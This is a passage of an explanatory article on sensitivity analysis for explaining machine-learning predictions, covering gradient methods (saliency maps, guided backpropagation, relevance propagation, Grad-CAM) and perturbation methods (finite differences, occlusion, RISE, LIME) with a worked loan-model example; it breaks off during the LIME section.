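# Sensitivity Analysis for Explaining Model Decisions

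## What does it mean for a model's output to be sensitive to an input?

Sensitivity analysis studies how the output of a system depends on its inputs. Engineers, economists and environmental scientists use it to find which assumptions most affect a simulation's result. In machine learning, the system is a trained model, such as a program that classifies images or scores loan applications, and the usual aim is to explain one of its decisions. An analyst slightly changes or removes one feature, which is a single component of the input such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, and records how much the output changes.

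Sensitivity methods fall into two families. Gradient methods use calculus to calculate how very small changes to the input affect the output. Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again, so they do not need access to the model's internals. Developers use both to look for mistakes in their models, and auditors use them to check whether a model treats people differently by race or sex. Both have known problems. A feature that matters can receive a score of zero, a slight change to the input can change the explanation, and people often draw conclusions that the scores do not support.

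### A loan model

Mathematically, a trained model is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. Take an invented lender whose model uses three features. Income and debt are in units of $50,000, and postcode is 1 for applicants who live in one particular district and 0 for everyone else. The model computes

z = 1.2 · income − 2.0 · debt + 0.1 · postcode

The number z is the class score, or logit: the raw number that a classifier gives to a class, in this case "approve". It can be any number, positive or negative. To turn it into a probability, the model applies the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes every score into the range between 0 and 1 and gives exactly 0.5 when z is 0. (An image classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand class scores and converts them together, so that the probabilities add up to 1.)

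For an applicant who earns $50,000, owes $25,000 and lives in the district, the input is (1.0, 0.5, 1.0). The score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the probability of approval is 0.574.

Suppose the debt rises by $5,000, which raises that feature by 0.1, and the other features stay the same. The score drops to 0.1, and the probability falls by 0.0495 to 0.525. In its most literal sense, sensitivity is how much the output changes when one feature changes and the others do not.

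The derivative of the output with respect to a feature, which is its rate of change, gives almost the same answer without a second run. Covert and Lee (2022), in their lecture *Propagation-based explanations*, write it as a limit. They change the feature by a small amount ε, divide the change in the output by ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. For the score z, the derivative with respect to debt is the weight, −2.0. For the probability, the weight is multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve at this applicant's score. That slope is p(1 − p) = 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.2445, so the derivative is −0.489 per unit of debt. A rise of 0.1 in debt should therefore lower the probability by 0.0489.

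The true figure was 0.0495. The estimate is slightly off because the derivative approximates the curve with a straight line, and the gap widens as the change in debt gets bigger. For an extra $50,000 of debt, the derivative predicts a fall of 0.489, but the model's probability falls by 0.420.

The gradient is the list of all the derivatives at one input. For this applicant it is (1.2, −2.0, 0.1) for the score and (0.293, −0.489, 0.024) for the probability. The sign of each entry gives the direction of the effect, and its absolute value gives the steepness. When several features change at once, multiplying each change by its derivative and adding the results approximates the change in the output. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) bases its method on this approximation, which holds only near the original input. The derivatives of a large neural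 network can't be read off its formula, but backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the features in one backward pass.

A model's sensitivity to an input depends on which output one differentiates. For a richer applicant with a score of 4, the probability of approval is 0.982, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. The derivative of the probability with respect to debt therefore shrinks from −0.489 to −0.035, while the derivative of the score is still −2.0.

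Postcode raises a different difficulty because its derivative describes a slight move away from 1, and the feature cannot take a value such as 1.01. Covert and Lee warn that small changes are meaningless for discrete features like this one. The sensible comparison is between 1 and 0, and changing the value from 1 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.025. This agrees with the derivative here only because the postcode's weight is so small.

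All these numbers describe the model rather than the world. As Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position Paper*, the predictive model alone cannot be used to determine whether debt causes people to default.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The feature to which a score is most sensitive may not be the one that contributed most to it. This applicant's score is most sensitive to debt, which has a weight of 2.0 in magnitude, compared with 1.2 for income. But income contributed more, adding 1.2 to the score while debt subtracted 1.0. Either feature can correctly be said to have mattered most, depending on whether that refers to sensitivity or contribution.

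Sensitivities and contributions are both called attributions, meaning scores given to each feature for its part in one prediction. Only a contribution needs a baseline, the reference input that stands for a feature's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by noting that people ordinarily assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For an image classifier, they suggest a black image. For the loan model, the simplest baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the score is 0, and each feature's contribution is then its weight times its value.

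| Feature | Value | Sensitivity of the score | Sensitivity of the probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.293 | 1.2 |
| Debt | 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.489 | −1.0 |
| Postcode | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.3, the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. This property is called completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a linear model like this one, any attribution method satisfying completeness and two other common axioms reduces to gradient times input, so there is little room to argue about the right contributions.

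Sensitivity analysis explains how a model's output varies, not the output's value. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a common version that scores each feature by its squared derivative. For the loan applicant, those scores are 1.44, 4.00 and 0.01. They add up to 5.45, the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the model's score varies around this applicant. This sum is unrelated to the model's score of 0.3. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues say, sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not the more basic question of what makes it a car.

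*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from investment. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

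The difference also shows up when researchers test the methods on problems with known answers. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), plain gradients were close to one across cases for each of the three features with a linear effect. The gradients described the slopes correctly but could not show how much each feature had added to a particular prediction, because they did not take the feature's value into account.

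*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that no single set of per-feature scores can both measure sensitivity and add up to the model's output, even for linear models. A linear model has one weight per feature plus a constant, so one score per feature is too few numbers to summarise it. The loan model shows the conflict even without a constant, because its gradient is the same for every applicant, while contributions that add up to an applicant's score have to change whenever that score does.

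Ancona and colleagues hold that people usually want an explanation to show each input's contribution. That seems right for an applicant who asks why the score came out as it did, but less clearly right for one who asks what to do next. Paying off $5,000 of debt raises the score by 0.2, while earning $5,000 more raises it by only 0.12.

Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares this applicant with a typical successful one, who earns $45,000, owes $10,000, lives in the same district and has a score of 0.78. Income now contributes 0.12, debt −0.60 and postcode nothing. Debt's contribution is now larger in magnitude than income's, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Sensitivities avoid this problem but depend on units. If the lender recorded debt in units of $10,000, its weight would shrink from −2.0 to −0.4 and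 income would look more influential. Debt's contribution, measured from zero, would still be −1.0.

### One applicant or all of them

So far the question has been about one applicant, but a regulator may care more about which features most influence the lender's decisions as a whole. Scholbeck and colleagues call the first kind of analysis local because it examines a single point in the space of possible inputs, and the second global because it varies the inputs together across the whole space.

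The distinction hardly matters for the loan model's score, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient can differ from one applicant to the next, and may change sign. If an extra year of age raised the score for half the applicants and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the average derivative would be zero, and age would look irrelevant even though the model used it for every applicant.

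Horel and colleagues avoid the cancellation by squaring the derivatives. Their local measure is the squared derivative for one person, rescaled so that the features' scores add up to 100. For the loan applicant, it gives debt 73, income 26 and postcode less than 1. Their global measure averages the squared derivatives over the training data, takes the square root and rescales in the same way. They applied it to a network trained on 25,000 records of credit card customers, each with 23 features. A repayment status feature ranked first. They then retrained a smaller network on the roughly ten features that made up 90% of the total importance, and its error rate was 18.5%, compared with 18.7% with all 23. The global ranking had evidently identified features that the network could do without, but it does not explain any single customer's prediction.

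In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) make the same observation about insurance pricing, where the features that matter most to one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the portfolio.

*The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, reports criticism of analysts who test a model around one point and then draw conclusions about the model in general. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) contains the opposite complaint, that global analysis gives little insight into individual cases, and combines global and local analysis. Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" differently. Their local attributions are sensitivities and their global ones are contributions, and both concern a single prediction.

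### Other things called sensitivity

The word has several further meanings, and some of them turn up in the same papers.

In medical statistics, sensitivity is the true-positive rate. If 100 borrowers default and a model flagged 80 of them in advance, its sensitivity is 80%. This rate measures accuracy and involves no change to any feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" as the name of an axiom for attributions. Its first part requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The second part requires an attribution of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Plain gradients measure sensitivity in the ordinary sense but violate the first part, because the output can be flat at the input. Ancona and colleagues added "Sensitivity-n", which requires the attributions of any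 n features to add up to the change in output when one removes those features together.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines sensitivity as a property of the explanation, not of the model. It is the largest change in the attributions that a small change to the input can produce, and "instability" is a clearer name for it. Low values are generally better, although an explanation that was identical for every input would have zero sensitivity but be useless.

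In causal inference, a sensitivity analysis checks how well a finding would hold up if the researchers had failed to measure some factor. In work on discrimination, a "sensitive feature" is a protected characteristic such as race or sex, whether or not the model's output depends on it.

### From statistics to machine learning

Razavi and colleagues trace sensitivity analysis to the design of experiments, a set of statistical methods from the early twentieth century for learning as much as possible from expensive field or laboratory trials. It became a separate discipline in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers let scientists rerun simulated experiments many times. Meanwhile, statisticians developed a related tool, the influence function, which shows how much removing a single data point changes an estimate.

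Sensitivity analysis came to artificial intelligence through expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules and evidence supplied by specialists. A doctor who received a diagnosis from such a program wanted to know which findings had led to it, so some researchers deleted findings and observed how the conclusion changed. *Explaining Evidential Analyses* (Strat and Lowrance, 1989) describes an explanation facility based on sensitivity analysis for systems that weigh uncertain evidence. These systems had previously offered only rudimentary explanations.

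Machine learning researchers later reinvented much of this. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that their field grew up largely apart from sensitivity analysis and often failed to credit it. For example, a method of splitting a function into simpler parts dates from 1948, and sensitivity analysts built on it for decades. A version of it reappeared in machine learning in 2001 as partial dependence. Scholbeck and colleagues conclude that interpreting a machine learning model is itself a form of sensitivity analysis. Their complaint about credit is fair, but their definition of sensitivity analysis includes any study of how inputs influence outputs, which is so broad that it is hard to see what would not count.

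Machine learning added an emphasis on explaining individual predictions. Most earlier work on neural networks had ranked features for a whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, called this the "ensemble view" and proposed explaining each prediction separately, using the gradient of the class probability at that input.

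## How do gradients identify the features behind a prediction?

Baehrens and colleagues called the gradient of the class probability an explanation vector. With two classes, they used the probability of the positive class, so a positive entry means that increasing that feature raises the probability. The loan applicant's explanation vector, (0.293, −0.489, 0.024), points in the direction in which the probability of approval rises fastest.

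For more than two classes, they differentiated the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, which reverses the signs. A positive entry then means that increasing the feature would make the predicted class less likely. If the lender approved our applicant, the vector under this convention would be (−0.293, 0.489, −0.024). Both conventions give the same information, but anyone who confuses them will read the explanation backwards.

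### Classifiers that give no probabilities

Many classifiers of the time did not output a probability that could be differentiated. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the most similar training examples, so its output stays constant until a vote changes. A support vector machine computes a score whose sign gives the class. But in a common version, the score approaches zero far from the training data, and its derivative there can point towards the wrong class.

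Baehrens and colleagues' solution was to imitate the classifier with a smooth one. They recorded the label that the classifier gave to each of a set of points and placed a bell-shaped curve over every point. The estimated probability of a class at input x is then

p(class | x) = (total height at x of the curves over points with that label) / (total height at x of all the curves)

The imitation of the original classifier is a Parzen window estimate, which has a derivative everywhere. Its only setting is the width of the curves, chosen so that its predictions differ from the original classifier's as rarely as possible. For a support vector machine that told handwritten twos from eights, the predictions differed on 2% of the test images.

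The explanation describes the imitation, which is fitted only to the labels the original classifier assigns. Two classifiers that agree on every label therefore get identical explanations, even if they work differently inside. Baehrens and colleagues also warn that fitting the imitation requires care when there are many features, although the original classifier can label as many new points as the analyst wants.

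Explanations of individual predictions can reveal that a classifier put two examples in the same class for opposite reasons. In a small experiment on irises, a nearest-neighbour classifier separated *Iris versicolor* from a class containing both *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. The explanation vectors showed that *Iris setosa* differed from *Iris versicolor* by having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* by having larger ones.

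### Finding toxic substructures

Baehrens and colleagues' main study concerned drug discovery, where chemists need to avoid compounds that cause mutations in DNA. It used 6,512 compounds with results from the Ames test, the standard laboratory test for such mutations. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers trained a Gaussian process classifier, which produces probabilities, on 2,000 compounds and computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Given one mutagenic and one non-mutagenic compound, the classifier would rank the mutagenic one higher about 84% of the time.

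Ten of the features were substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic, and nine of them had mostly positive gradients. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by mean gradient, these nine had a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Few compounds in the data contained it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect. Five other features were substructures known to make toxic ones harmless. Their mean rank was 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140 for five features.

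The model was not given the list of toxic substructures, so a chemist without that list could have recovered most of it from the gradients. But the study tests the model and the explanation together. The low rank of aromatic nitrosamine was probably an accurate reflection of a gap in what the model had learned, and a chemist would have been wrong to take it as evidence about the molecule.

An epoxide is a substructure that usually makes a molecule mutagenic. Among compounds containing one, its gradient was positive for almost all non-steroids but just below zero for almost all steroids, a family that includes many hormones. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, and the model had learned this from the data. An average over all compounds would have hidden the exception, because epoxides are generally toxic. Aliphatic nitrosamine also seemed less harmful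 in steroids, though the pattern was less clear. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of the nitrosamine pattern, so it should be treated as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

They also noticed that the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, for example where the probability is at its peak.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a deep network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They started from a case in which the answer is obvious. Suppose the class score S is a linear function of the image I, with the pixel values written out as one long list:

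S(I) = w · I + b

As in the loan model, the size of each weight then shows how much its feature affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w now serves as the weights. One backward pass computes all of it, so there is no need to change the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image one at a time.

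Each pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among them as the pixel's saliency. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, its saliency is 0.05. They repeated this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image and displayed the average as a picture. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the brightest pixels.

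Ancona and colleagues point out that taking absolute values makes it impossible to tell from the map which evidence is for the class and which is against it.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object. They tested this by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which programs draw boxes around objects. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. Because the saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's face, they used a colour segmentation algorithm to extend the object region to similar pixels. They then drew the box around the largest connected region.

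The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The winner was trained on images with the objects' positions marked, whereas Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with only class labels. Their entry from the year before had used marked positions and had a higher error, 50.0%.

The localization result was impressive for a network that nobody had trained to locate anything, but it is weaker evidence that the maps explain decisions. The result was partly due to the segmentation algorithm. A classifier may also rely on the background, in which case an accurate map should highlight the background instead of the object. Cai (2025) complains in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that researchers still often confuse the ability to locate objects with the ability to explain predictions.

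### Variants of the gradient

The simplest variant, the squared derivative, keeps the features in the same order but exaggerates the gaps between them. In the loan model, the score is 1.7 times as sensitive to debt as to income, and squaring raises that ratio to 2.8.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and keeps the sign. The product estimates how much the feature contributed to the prediction, relative to a baseline of zero. Researchers first proposed the method because it made saliency maps sharper, but Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from multiplying by the original image. The method also gives any pixel with a value of zero an attribution of zero, even if the model depends heavily on that pixel being dark.

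Other methods alter the backward pass. Most of them change how it treats rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU only if the unit's input on the forward pass was positive. An older visualisation method, the deconvolutional network, instead lets the backward signal through only if that signal is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both conditions and called the result guided backpropagation. The table uses invented numbers to show what passes through four units under each rule.

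| Number entering the ReLU | Signal coming back | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures because it discards every signal from neurons that would lower the activation of interest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it therefore cannot identify features that count against a class. Its result is also no longer a gradient (Springenberg and colleagues themselves call it an "imputed version" of one), so its values do not measure how the output would respond to a change in the input. The pictures may also reveal little about the particular model, since they look much the same after a researcher replaces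 the network's weights with random numbers.

#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide up the output instead of measuring its slope. Their method starts with the output value, which they call relevance, and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron k shares its relevance R among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

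share of neuron i = R · (aᵢ wᵢₖ) / (sum of a · w over all the inputs of neuron k)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1. The contributions add up to 3, so the first input receives 6 × 4/3 = 8 and the second 6 × (−1)/3 = −2. These shares add up to the original 6, which Bach and colleagues call a conservation law. Once relevance has been passed back to the pixels, those with positive relevance are evidence for the class and those with negative relevance are evidence against it.

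Conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad rule that shares relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the loan applicant, this rule would divide the score of 0.3 into 0.157 for income, 0.130 for debt and 0.013 for postcode. The total is right, but the applicant's debt counts in favour of approval. The proportional rule gives the correct values of 1.2 for income, −1.0 for debt and 0.1 for postcode.

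When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator in the proportional rule is close to zero and the shares become enormous. A common fix adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator. Ancona and colleagues proved that, if ε is negligible and all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, this version gives exactly the same attributions as gradient times input. They also found that it failed to produce meaningful attributions with some other kinds of unit.

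In a ReLU network, the simplest form of relevance propagation is therefore equivalent to gradient times input, despite its very different motivation. But practitioners often use different rules in different layers, and the equivalence then no longer holds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that such combinations have been more faithful in experiments than any single rule.

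#### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the time, turns an image into a stack of feature maps. These are coarse grids, often 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer, and each records where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because it represents complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but still keeps track of their positions.

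Grad-CAM differentiates the class score y with respect to every cell of every map. It averages the derivatives over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

weight of map k = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(sum over k of weight of map k × Aᵏ)

It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The calculation resembles gradient times input, but it uses the internal feature maps as the input and averages the gradients.

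The coarse map is better than pixel gradients at separating classes. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture whichever class Selvaraju and colleagues asked about, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal in question. They also compared Grad-CAM with Simonyan and colleagues' method on a single network. Grad-CAM's top-5 localisation error was 46.41% and the pixel gradients' was 51.46%. (The first figure almost matches the 46.4% from 2013 by coincidence, since the networks and images were different.)

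Grad-CAM's map is coarse, so a 14 by 14 grid can show that the network responded to the cat, but not whether the cat's stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiplied the map by guided backpropagation, which adds finer detail but introduces that method's faults. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards information about where the gradient was large. HiResCAM, a later variant, keeps this information by multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell.

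### Class score or probability

Baehrens et al. differentiated the probability, while Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. differentiated the class score. In the loan model, both derivatives rank the features the same way, because the slope of the logistic curve multiplies every derivative by the same amount. The rankings can differ when a model has three or more classes.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of the softmax, the function that converts class scores into probabilities. With a little rearrangement, their result for class c is

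∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (sum over every class k of p_k · (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x))

where p is a probability and z a class score. The gradient of the probability therefore compares the class with its rivals, and the likelier rivals count for more.

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. Making the animal furrier raises both scores by 3 per unit, while making its pupils narrower raises the cat score by 1 and leaves the dog score unchanged. The derivative of the cat score is therefore three times as large for fur as for pupils. The derivative of the cat probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24 for pupils but zero for fur, because fur is equally strong evidence for a cat and a dog.

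Simonyan and colleagues used the class score rather than the class probability to exclude the scores of other classes. They explained this choice when discussing a related technique, which generates an image to represent a class. An image can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores, and the images they generated by maximising the probability were less clear.

Class-score gradients, however, can change without affecting any prediction. Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the input, it can change the gradients in any way. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of an individual class score is meaningless on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates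 the problem by altering an image classifier so that the added quantity depends on one corner of a late layer. Grad-CAM maps based on class scores became badly distorted, while those based on probabilities did not change.

Such a network would be built only to make this point, but the usual training objective depends only on a network's probabilities, so it does not constrain a term added equally to every class score. Lerma and Lucas observe that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities and very different class-score maps.

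The gradients of probabilities shrink when the model is confident, as they did for the richer loan applicant. In an extreme example from Cai, a network classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when based on the probability, but succeeded when based on the class score. The probability worked better for another photograph, of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, where the class-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog and the probability map did not.

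Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the class score and the log probability, which worked on both photographs. However, the sum still contains a class score, so the objection about added quantities still applies. Differentiating the difference between two class scores avoids both problems, because anything added to both scores cancels out and no softmax flattens the result. The analyst must then name the rival class, which seems reasonable because "why a cat and not a dog?" is usually a clearer question than "why a cat?".

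Advice conflicts on whether particular methods should use gradients of class scores or of probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, including for methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with class scores because it suffers from shrinking gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite for both kinds of method, and no consistent winner for plain gradients. Until someone explains the disagreement, analysts should at least state which output they differentiated to produce a saliency map.

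### Methods in current use

The gradient calculations from the 2009 and 2013 experiments have lasted better than the models they were applied to. The top prediction of Simonyan and colleagues' network was wrong 39.7% of the time, and few people would now choose a Gaussian process with 142 counts as inputs to predict toxicity.

Grad-CAM and related methods remain widely used for image classifiers, largely because they require little computation. Cai tested several of them on 50,000 images with twelve networks. On one network, Grad-CAM processed all the images in 30 minutes, while a related method that perturbs the image instead of using gradients took more than 32 hours.

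Relevance propagation is now also used on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Sarpong and Commey describe it as one of two standard attribution methods for them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that two operations in a transformer break the conservation law, so relevance propagation needed new rules. The first is attention, which computes new weights for every input to determine how much each word draws on the others. The second is layer normalisation, which rescales each word's numbers by their own mean and variance. Some methods restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants during the backward pass. Another, AttnLRP, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

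In practice, relevance propagation has also become a form of gradient times input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, modifying the backward pass and leaving the rest of the computation to standard software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does much the same for forecasting models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores while a model is running to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text. For text, researchers differentiate with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word, since a word itself cannot change slightly.

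Other methods also use plain gradients. To find which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour, researchers can replace one part's activation with its value from a different input and rerun the model. Doing this for every part is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. *RelP* (2025) multiplies by a coefficient from relevance propagation instead, on the grounds that gradients in very large networks are noisy.

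## How does changing or removing features show what a prediction depends on?

Computing a gradient requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders often lack. Fel, Cadène and colleagues point out in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) that companies commonly use neural networks they don't own and can reach only through a web service. Most perturbation methods still work in that situation. The simplest changes one number, while others remove thousands of random combinations of features.

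### Nudging one feature

An analyst can estimate a derivative without calculus by keeping the small change ε at a fixed size instead of shrinking it towards zero:

sensitivity to feature i ≈ (f(x with ε added to feature i) − f(x)) / ε

This is called a finite difference. For the loan applicant, the earlier increase of 0.1 in debt gives an estimate of −0.495 per unit, while the true derivative is −0.489. Moving the debt by 0.1 in both directions and dividing the difference between the two outputs by 0.2 gives −0.487, which is closer but takes almost twice as many queries.

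Making ε smaller improves the estimate only up to a point. If the lender's website shows probabilities as whole percentages, an extra $50 of debt doesn't change the displayed probability. Decision trees cause a similar problem. They sort applicants with questions such as "is the debt above $30,000?", so their output is constant between thresholds and almost every small change to an input gives an estimate of zero.

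Images have too many features to test one at a time. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so slightly changing the brightness of each one separately takes 50,176 queries, plus one for the original image. Making larger changes to larger regions takes fewer queries and makes the effect on the prediction easier to detect.

### Covering part of an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The method is known as occlusion, and the score of a patch is

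attribution of patch = f(original image) − f(image with the patch covered)

In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest internal activity therefore did not show what the prediction depended on most.

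Covering a 224 by 224 pixel image one square at a time, with 16 by 16 pixel squares that do not overlap, takes 196 queries. Bau (2024) complains in *Salience Maps* that the size and shape of the squares are arbitrary, and both affect the result. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on a network that finds floods in satellite radar images. Larger squares received larger scores because they removed more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also covered the banks, so its score reflected both. Superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, followed the outlines in the image better.

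Covering one patch at a time also misses the combined effect of covering several. Fel and colleagues give the example of a face, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely affect the prediction, but hiding both may change it a lot.

When features work together, the scores can also count the same effect twice. Suppose 0 stands for a missing feature. The function f = x₁ · x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), and removing either feature reduces the output to 0. Each feature therefore gets a score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice the output. Each score correctly describes the effect of removing that feature, but the two scores cannot be shares of the output.

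### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once. Each of their masks starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random position. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens some regions to black and leaves others visible. After querying the model on N masked images, they compute

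importance of pixel = (sum over masks of f(masked image) × the mask's value at that pixel) / (N × the average mask value)

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, a pixel's score is the mean prediction when that pixel is included. A pixel scores highly if the model tends to remain confident when that pixel is visible.

The coarse grid avoids two problems with masking pixels independently. The output can change erratically, and there would be 2^50,176 possible masks to sample from, compared with 2^49 for a 7 by 7 grid.

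For f = x₁ · x₂, the four possible masks are equally likely, and the output is 1 only when both features are present. Half of the masks that keep either feature also keep the other, so RISE gives x₁ and x₂ an importance of 0.5 each. But a third feature that the function ignored would still get 0.25, the average output over all masks. A positive RISE score therefore does not show that a pixel matters, and only the differences between pixels' scores are informative.

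Petsiuk and colleagues used the method to investigate why a network had found a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which a developer could check.

### Fitting a linear model to perturbed copies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME approximates the model near one input with a linear model that a person can read.

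1. Divide the input into recognisable parts, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed, and query the model on every copy. In images, grey replaces the removed superpixels.
3. Give each copy z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.
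4. Select a small number of parts, and fit a linear model g that uses only those parts.

The fitting step minimises

sum over copies z of weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

and the coefficients of g are the attributions.

The choice of σ affects the scores. For f = x₁ · x₂, there are four possible copies. If they all count equally, the best fit is g = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, where z is 1 for a present feature and 0 for a missing one, so each feature scores 0.5. As σ shrinks, the copy with both features missing counts for less, and both coefficients rise towards 1, the score occlusion gives each feature.

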